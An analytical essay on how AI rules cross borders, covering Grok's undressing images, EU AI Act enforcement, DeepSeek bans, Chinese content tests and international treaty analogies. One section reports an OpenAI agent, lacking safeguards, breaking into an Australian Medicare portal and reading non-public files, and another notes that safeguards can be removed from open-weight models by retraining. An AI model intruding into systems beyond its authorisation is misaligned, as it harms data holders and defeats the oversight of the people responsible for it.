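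The next table gives invented yearly costs, in millions of dollars, for a developer choosing among these options. The developer makes $200 million in profit in a large country and $20 million in a small one. If the state acts, defying its rules costs the developer all its profit in that country plus a fine equal to a quarter of that profit.

| | Follow the rule worldwide | Separate version | Withdraw | Disobey |
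|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country, rule that few customers elsewhere mind | **10** | 30 | 200 | 250 |
| Large country, rule that customers elsewhere dislike | 300 | **30** | 200 | 250 |
| Small country, same disliked rule | 300 | 30 | **20** | 25 |
| Large country, disliked rule, one chance in ten that the state acts | 300 | 30 | 200 | **25** |

A strict rule therefore spreads abroad only under fairly special conditions. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, sets them out to explain why companies around the world often follow European Union rules on matters such as chemicals and privacy. The market must be too big to give up, and the regulator must be able to enforce strict rules and have the political will to make them. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which investors can take elsewhere. Making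 one product must also be cheaper or easier for the company than making several. Bradford adds that companies already following the strict rule may ask their own governments to adopt it, so that local rivals bear the same burden.

The last condition is the doubtful one for AI. A company can run one model everywhere and filter it differently in each country, based on the user's IP address, so norms on what a model may say or draw are easy to keep local. Norms on the developer's conduct are harder to confine to one country, because a developer that tests a model for weapons knowledge before releasing it in Europe has tested the same model that Americans use.

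Even then, the developer can release the model later in Europe than elsewhere, or not release it there at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. A developer also cannot apply a single strict standard everywhere if two countries demand opposite things.

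### Grok under three kinds of pressure

xAI added an "edit image" feature to Grok in the second half of December 2025. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the flood of undressed pictures began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January (444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) gives the figure). That is about 190 a minute. The group put the number showing children at about 23,000.

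Outcry led to the first change. NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* reports that by 5 January a European Commission spokesman had called the images illegal and Paris prosecutors had added them to an existing inquiry into X. X restricted the feature on 8 January, before any country had blocked Grok, but only by limiting public image generation and editing to paying subscribers, who could still use it to undress people in images. Musk also put the blame on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

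Indonesia and Malaysia then became the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines followed. As pressure grew, X went further and said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or underwear. The first blocks came within days of the start of Ofcom's investigation, so it is hard to tell which did more to prompt X's decision.

The blocks won promises from X. The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* reports that Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X committed in writing to improve the service and obey the law. Officials said they would test X's measures themselves and could suspend Grok again. Malaysia had already lifted its restriction after X took preventive steps. Both governments could act without waiting for a long legal process to end, so the penalty took effect while the breach was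 still in the news.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January because it considered X's changes insufficient. It can fine X up to 6% of its turnover under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their services and reduce them. One question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's functions, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

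Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports to the Commission mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Yet the investigation was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. An earlier case against X also moved slowly. The Commission opened it in December 2023, fined X €120 million two years later for faults such as its misleading blue checkmarks, and accepted the company's remedies in July 2026.

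The US government has made enforcement riskier for European regulators. In December 2025, Trump imposed travel restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026). When Britain was considering a ban on X, a US State Department official compared the idea to Russian censorship. A regulator that enforces its rules now risks retaliation against its whole country, much as a cheated eBay buyer who left a bad rating once risked getting one in return.

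In Britain, negotiation has so far changed the product more than any ruling has. Ofcom reported in October that it was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Grok's developer, since renamed SpaceXAI, nevertheless stopped that service from producing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later blocked people with British internet addresses from using the service to make or view pornography, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. The last two measures apply only in Britain, so they do not protect children elsewhere, such as in Ireland.

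The promises did not end the abuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cites findings by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when users said that the subjects had not consented. Public outcry, blocking and the threat of legal action together seem to have stopped the easiest way of getting such pictures, at least on X, but they did not make the company enforce the norm thoroughly.

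### Europe's ban on undressing people

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three offences: a company putting an AI system on the EU market to make such content, a company putting one there without reasonable measures to prevent it, and a deployer using a system to make it. The ban also applies to foreign developers who serve European residents. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

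The duty to take reasonable measures matters most for Grok. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, cited by 444, this duty can apply to an ordinary image generator if users can predictably get such pictures out of it without real technical changes. A regulator can check this by typing requests into the generator. The older investigation is harder because it requires judging from a company's paperwork whether it assessed a risk diligently.

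Enforcement began unevenly. On the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still open that day. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national authorities that the AI Act requires, fifteen months after the deadline. Eleven other countries had only temporary ones, it adds.

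Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the ones it had. The objection has some merit, but the older law regulates platforms and barely addresses small websites that exist only to digitally undress people. A study of 181 such sites found that they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Most of their owners care much less than Apple does about their reputation in Brussels.

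### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers of the most advanced models must address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

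These are mostly norms of conduct, so they have a better chance of spreading than a rule about pictures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in some other way.

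The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. The Office sent one set of questions to developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are not good enough.

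By early December, these requests were the only known use of the new powers, and they had led to no public fine and no order to change a model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI had said before August that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months may be too soon to expect a penalty, given how long the cases against X have taken. The Commission also has to weigh American anger. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price.

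### The agent in the Medicare portal

Regulators can only ask about breaches they suspect. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, look into Australian medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards. After failing to get unpublished data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

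Nobody in Australia noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for tips from the public |
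| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long. His own officials were not eager for publicity either. One wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

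A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he promised immediate notice in future and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. The government set up a task force, began examining whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It has not announced a penalty.

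Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written, which makes prompt reporting harder to enforce. Suppose a company that reports a breach loses R in reputation and repairs, while one that keeps quiet loses P if someone finds out, which has probability d. A company that cares only about its losses will report if R ≤ dP. With d at 5%, the penalty for concealment has to be at least 20 times the loss from reporting. Anger at OpenAI's late notice raises R as well as P, so the Australians could discourage the next company from reporting at all unless they clearly treat silence as the worse offence.

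Some evidence suggests that companies will report incidents without being forced. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But OpenAI began its review only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public.

### DeepSeek and the limits of a ban

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests, along with a free chatbot app. Governments were more worried about where users' data went than about the model's output. The company stored the data in China, where the state can demand access.

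Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected. The company, which had hardly any presence in Europe, replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply or withdraw, without success. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged the two companies to consider removing it.

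South Korea had more success. DeepSeek admitted it had not taken enough account of Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025. The Korean authority found that the app had sent users' data abroad without their consent. This data included what users typed, which went to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Korea.

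Other governments restricted only their own use of DeepSeek. Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices within weeks of R1's release, and several American states and the Czech Republic made similar rules. Such bans are easy to enforce because a government can inspect its own devices, but they do not require DeepSeek to change anything.

All these measures targeted the app or DeepSeek's own service. They did not affect R1 itself, which other companies had already copied. Microsoft, for instance, was offering it to business customers from its own servers by the end of January. This improved privacy because the customers' data no longer went to China.

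### China's rules on what a model may say

China regulates the opinions that a model expresses, and it has more control over Chinese developers than foreign governments do. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. They also forbid discrimination, violence and false information, so the rules combine political control with aims that many other countries share.

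A technical document from February 2024 turned these principles into tests. A developer had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. A second bank held at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. Another set held at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and politics. The model could refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse every sensitive question.

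China's content rules have worked well by the state's own standards. A service that can sway public opinion must register before it opens to the public, so the authorities can keep it out of the whole Chinese market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, partly because of these rules and partly because of security concerns and American policy.

China's rules also affected users abroad, who had not agreed to them. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square with foreign users and gave them the official Chinese position on Taiwan. This looks like the Brussels effect, with Beijing's rules in place of the EU's, but it did not last where people had access to the model itself. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the result as R1 1776.

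### Models that nobody can recall

Perplexity removed political censorship from DeepSeek's R1 to make R1 1776, but the same method can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. DeepSeek cannot correct R1 1776, and no government can make it do so. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but cannot delete copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

European law is hard to apply to people who modify a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards can need a tiny fraction of that. The ban on AI systems that digitally undress people is stricter because it also covers anyone who puts such a system on the market, however it was built.

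The remaining option is to act against those who make the altered model easy to use. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people reach them through a hosting company, which a state can regulate. App stores, search engines and payment firms can also cut off a site that sells undressed pictures, and the Commission has taken a first step by questioning Apple and Google. These measures don't stop a person who runs a small image generator at home.

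How much time regulators have depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, and some models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the practical gap may be longer. If the estimate is roughly right, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January could be in a freely downloadable one by spring, while the European Commission is still reviewing the developer's answers.

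### Which rules have crossed a border?

Foreign governments have made companies change visible features of a product. X restricted Grok's image editing, and DeepSeek rewrote its privacy terms for Koreans. In both cases officials could find the fault by examining the product or its data traffic, the fix was cheap, and the company wanted to stay in the country. Enforcement was also easier in the Grok case because governments with very different ideas about sex and free speech all condemned the pictures. Indonesia bans pornography in general, while most of Europe objected only to the lack of consent and the abuse of children, yet they could demand the same change.

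Countries did not always need shared values to enforce their rules. South Korea is only a medium-sized market, but it was able to suspend an app and get a remedy without agreeing with China about privacy. But that remedy covered only its own people, as did the one Britain got over pornography on Grok.

No foreign government has yet publicly forced a developer to test a frontier model more thoroughly, delay its release or report an accident on time. The EU now has the legal power to demand some of this, and its market is large enough to matter. OpenAI's promise to Australia comes closest to a rule that spreads across borders, because the company says it will immediately notify anyone its agents have harmed, in any country. OpenAI made the promise under public pressure from the Australian government, which had no law requiring such notice, and outsiders will have trouble checking whether the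 company keeps it.

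## Can parties who do not share values enforce a common rule?

Indonesia and the European Union demanded the same change to Grok for different reasons, and neither had to persuade the other. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have tried to explain how people with different values can keep a common rule. They disagree mainly about what the parties must still share.

### The same rule for different reasons

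In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society can last when its citizens will never agree about religion or the good life. He answered that they can form an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same basic principles of justice for reasons that come from their own beliefs. A religious person may support freedom of worship because they think forced faith is worthless, and a secular person may support it because they think people should run their own lives.

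In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, people keep to the principles even when their own side grows stronger. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. His example of a modus vivendi was the truce between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both thought a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so each would have stopped tolerating the other as soon as it became strong enough to win.

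People with different values could all support a norm against helping people make biological weapons. A Christian, an atheist and an official of the Chinese Communist Party can each find reasons in their own beliefs to prevent an epidemic, and they would still have those reasons if their side got ahead. Promises to develop AI more slowly look more like a truce. Several AI developers reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if rivals do, and a government that thinks it is winning the AI race has little reason to slow down.

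Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy who already want fair terms with one another, which is a lot to assume of rival companies and states. He thought a truce could grow into a consensus as people saw its benefits, but that takes time. He could also leave punishment to the state, whereas parties who have to enforce a principle themselves may agree on it and still hope that someone else will take on the work.

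### Agreeing on the case and not the theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people often find it easier to agree on a particular case than on a principle. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he gives the example of people who all want to protect endangered species. Some believe we have duties to nature, others worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can support the same protection without settling who is right. People who lose such a decision also lose less, because nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs.

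Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. Some AI researchers worry mainly about present harms such as biased decisions, and others about the dangers of much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could keep their own views and still work together on selected policies that serve both. Outside testing seems a good candidate, since an evaluator with access to a model can check for both bias and knowledge of weapons.

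Now suppose a woman asks Grok for a nude picture of herself. Europe's objection about consent no longer applies, but Indonesia's objection to pornography still does. Their agreement on the first case does not help here, because they objected for different reasons.

Sunstein also describes the opposite situation, where people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, yet people disagree about abortion. International declarations on AI tend to be agreements of this kind, which are easier to sign than to enforce.

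### Who decides what counts as a breach?

*What Is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models how people with different standards can punish together. Two buyers deal regularly with the same seller. Each has his own idea of what the seller must not do, and neither can be sure of the other's. Either can boycott the seller, but the seller can bear the loss of one buyer, so a buyer who boycotts alone gives up useful trade without deterring the seller.

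For example, suppose each buyer provides half of the seller's income and a breach gains the seller one period's income. If only one buyer would leave after a breach, the seller keeps the rule only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.67. If both would leave, 0.5 is enough. A seller with a δ of 0.6 will keep the rule only if it expects both buyers to leave after a breach.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution works in steps:

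1. A public source classifies the seller's conduct as acceptable or wrongful.
2. Each buyer compares this classification with his own standard. The two will not match, but he only has to ask whether he is better off with it than with no joint punishment at all.
3. When the seller does something on the wrongful list, both buyers boycott, even if one of them sees nothing wrong with it.
4. By joining in, that buyer shows the other that he still finds the arrangement worthwhile. The other can then expect his help next time and has a reason to offer his own.

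The second step limits how far the rule can depart from anyone's values. Suppose a hospital and a bank buy from the same AI developer. Both want it to report security breaches, but only the hospital minds if it hides the results of medical tests or changes the model without notice. Suppose also that each kind of violation costs a customer who minds it 3 units a year, and that helping to deter it costs each customer 1 unit a year.

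| What the common rule covers | Hospital's gain | Bank's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Security breaches | 2 | 2 |
| Security breaches and hidden test results | 4 | 1 |
| Security breaches, hidden test results and unannounced changes | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden test results only | 2 | −1 |

In the second row, the bank helps punish something it doesn't care about because it gets the hospital's help with security in return. In the third row, the bank gains nothing by taking part, and in the fourth it would be better off without the rule. The hospital and the bank don't have to agree on what matters, but the hospital can't put everything it wants into the rule.

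People must also be able to find out and understand what the public source has decided, and predict fairly well how it will treat a new case. The source should be stable and consistent, and it must have no rival that classifies the same act differently. Hadfield and Weingast point out that these are familiar features of law and that none of them requires a police force. *Law without the State* (2013) discusses medieval Iceland, which had no king. An official called the lawspeaker recited the law at a yearly assembly, and courts could declare a man an outlaw, but private people had to carry out the penalty.

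The model has only two buyers, and each knows the boycott will fail without him. With a thousand buyers, one buyer's participation hardly matters, so second-order free riding returns. The model therefore seems to suit a few large parties, such as governments and major business customers, better than millions of users.

AI also has too many public sources of judgment about what developers may do. The EU has a code of practice, China has its own tests, and the American companies have the White House Accord, under which each company chooses its own auditor. A developer condemned under one of these can often point to another that does not condemn it.

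### Order without common aims

Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that people would agree if they understood one another and themselves well enough. They think a society needs ways of handling conflict more than it needs common aims.

Conventions prevent many conflicts. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. People also follow conventions in what they approve and disapprove of, so a person usually knows what strangers will object to without knowing what they believe. Some conventions apply only within a family and others across a large group, and people switch between them all day. A chatbot could do the same without anyone having to decide whose values were better.

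This could ease many disagreements about what a model should say. It works less well for severe harm, because a virus designed with the help of a permissive model would also infect people in countries with stricter models. For such dangers, people in different settings need a common convention about when to object, and that is already a lot to share.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, from explicit norms, which people can state as rules. Governments have had little time to develop implicit norms about frontier models, so they will probably have to rely on explicit ones.

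### Easy to sign, hard to apply

An agreement between parties with different values can be so vague that it settles nothing. In February 2025, 58 countries at a summit in Paris signed a declaration calling for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). France signed, and so did China, which censors chatbots. The two governments could agree that AI should be open because neither had to say whether DeepSeek's chatbot was open.

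A text that everyone can accept may also leave out the main danger. Britain refused to sign the 2025 declaration, and the United States did not sign either. A British government spokesperson quoted in The Standard said the declaration did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security".

One response is to seek agreement only on the worst outcomes. In September 2025, more than 200 former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), who argued that if nations cannot agree on what to do with AI, they must at least agree on what it must never do. This is close to Sunstein's advice. But even the organisers, who shared a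 purpose, left specific red lines out of the text, partly because they were unsure how to word them.

Finally, a strong party can refuse to join. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, each party must be better off with the rule than without it. A country or company that leads in AI gives up more by accepting limits than one that is far behind, so this condition is harder to meet for the leader, and the rule achieves little unless the leader joins.

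### How unlike states banned chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons shows that states with very different values can overcome these problems, at least in part. After gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate with them. The protocol had no inspectors. When Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, killing up to 5,000 people in the town of Halabja alone, other governments did little to punish Iraq.

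The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. States and companies supported it for different reasons. The United States and Russia had huge stockpiles that were difficult to store and of doubtful use against well-equipped troops. Iran had suffered gas attacks. Poorer countries wanted access to chemicals for peaceful uses, and chemical companies wanted to protect their reputation and their exports.

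Besides interests, a shared sense of disgust may have helped, even among states that shared little else. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that governments had long treated gas as uncivilised, although they accepted other weapons that were no less cruel.

The convention also made staying out unattractive. Since 2000, it has forbidden members to trade certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies feared losing exports and pressed the Senate to approve the convention, which it did a few days before the convention came into force. Today 193 states belong. Egypt and North Korea do not, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

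The convention covers any toxic chemical, whether or not it is on a list, unless someone has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. It allows chlorine for cleaning a city's water, for example, but not for use in a bomb. The rule can therefore cover poisons that nobody has invented yet, but somebody has to judge what a chemical is for.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so, possibly because governments fear making a false accusation or facing a similar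 demand in return.

### Syria breaks the ban

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention within weeks of the attack and later gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

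But the attacks went on, often with chlorine. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but Russia used its Security Council veto to end their work. In 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name culprits itself. They did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. By then the United States had bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France.

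*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. Around 90% came after the 2013 attack on Ghouta. A government fighting for its survival gives little weight to losing a vote in The Hague years later, and Syria's ally Russia helped delay even that. Inspectors got much better access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

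Syria and Russia denied that the Syrian government had used gas, or blamed its opponents, rather than defend the use of gas. Their denials suggest that the norm against gas kept its standing even while Syria broke it. That probably did more to discourage other states from using gas than to protect people in Khan Shaykhun.

A ban of this kind would be harder to achieve for frontier models, because companies and armies both want the best ones, whereas chemical weapons made little money for anyone and most armies could do without them. Inspectors can count and burn a stock of sarin, but they could miss copies of a model's weights, because copying leaves the original intact.

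### How a norm spreads between states

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) described how such norms catch on. In the first stage, committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that something is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and enters a second stage, the cascade. Governments then adopt it largely because others have and they want to look respectable. In the third stage, people take the norm for granted, and officials and professionals apply it out of habit.

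Finnemore and Sikkink say that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. By May 1997, for example, around 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The one-third threshold is only a rough guide because some states matter more than others. They call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. For landmines, the critical states were those that made or used them, though the ban went ahead without the United States.

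A cascade can bring in governments that do not share the entrepreneurs' values, because they only have to care about their standing. This helps when values differ, but it also means that some governments may sign for appearances, as the Syrian case shows, and stop complying when they need to.

The United States and China are the critical states for AI safety norms. Landmine campaigners could protect many people by getting most countries to give up their mines, but if 190 countries that do not build frontier models agreed to test them properly, this would have little direct effect on any model.

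### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories listed in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) came from 20 countries, about a tenth of United Nations members.

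They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of ability. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

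The call does not create that institution, specify the levels or bind anyone (Hindustan Times, 2026). Governments as different as Spain's and Kazakhstan's have agreed on a principle, but they do not yet know whether they agree on how it applies to particular cases.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. ChannelNews (2026) suggests that some of them may have wanted to lead their own initiative. This seems right about France and Britain, which signed another declaration seven weeks later. Britain also plans to pursue safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Competing initiatives may still leave the world with several sets of standards, which is a danger in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

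The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a world agreement is the wrong priority. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations take years and leave companies free to carry on. He would rather governments enforced existing European law and laws against hacking, with fines in the billions or prison for executives. This would require no new agreement on values, but governments would have to be willing to act against some of the world's richest companies.

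### The Paris Call

The declaration France and Britain signed was the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*, which President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Early press reports counted six countries and ten companies. Together with the September call, this makes 24 countries, while a third of the UN's members would be about 64.

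The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models they control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want to align how they classify incidents.

If they manage this, they will have part of what Hadfield and Weingast think joint punishment requires, a public source that defines a serious failure for everyone. They have not yet built it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the call sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA says it lacks means of enforcement. Much of the wording is also open to interpretation. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk",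 and each will probably have its own view of when that is.

According to Libnanews (2026), the official announcement includes no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This flexibility probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it also means that a developer could satisfy one signatory and fail another without clearly breaking the agreement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

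The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they are willing to make some joint promises. BetaKit finds it unclear how effective the commitments can be without more support, especially from the two leading countries. No signatory has promised to treat non-signatories differently, whereas the chemical weapons treaty restricted trade with states that did not join.

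### Starting with biological weapons

A narrower agreement might attract the parties that have not joined broader ones. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that states begin with agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and systems that would let states verify one another's compliance.

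A rule against AI helping people make biological weapons has the best chance of an overlapping consensus. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans states from developing such weapons by any method, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. A new agreement would therefore have to add something, perhaps a duty on governments to make developers test their models and stop them from giving dangerous help.

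The 1972 convention also shows that states can all agree biological weapons are wrong and still be unable to tell whether one of them is breaking the rule. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. Members tried to negotiate an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

Writing the ban would be difficult too. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a substance is judged partly by its quantity, and a few grams of poison in a laboratory are easier to justify than ten tonnes. An AI model's answers can't be judged by quantity. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and one answer is enough. States might agree about flagrant requests but still disagree about thousands of ordinary biology questions.

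A ban on biological weapons would also have done nothing about other dangers, such as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal. Supporters can reply that a first agreement gives states practice in checking on one another, which they could later use in broader agreements. But a first agreement could equally let states claim they had dealt with the problem.

### The United States and China talk

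The leaders of the two critical states, Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and that analysts saw AI-designed biological weapons as a worry both leaders shared. Xi and President Biden had set a modest precedent in 2024 by agreeing that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

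At a second summit, in Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not fully agree on what to call the subject, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and the White House used his term in naming the talks. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not say it would use it. The talks went ahead under both names, a small example of parties agreeing on a practical step without settling the theory behind it.

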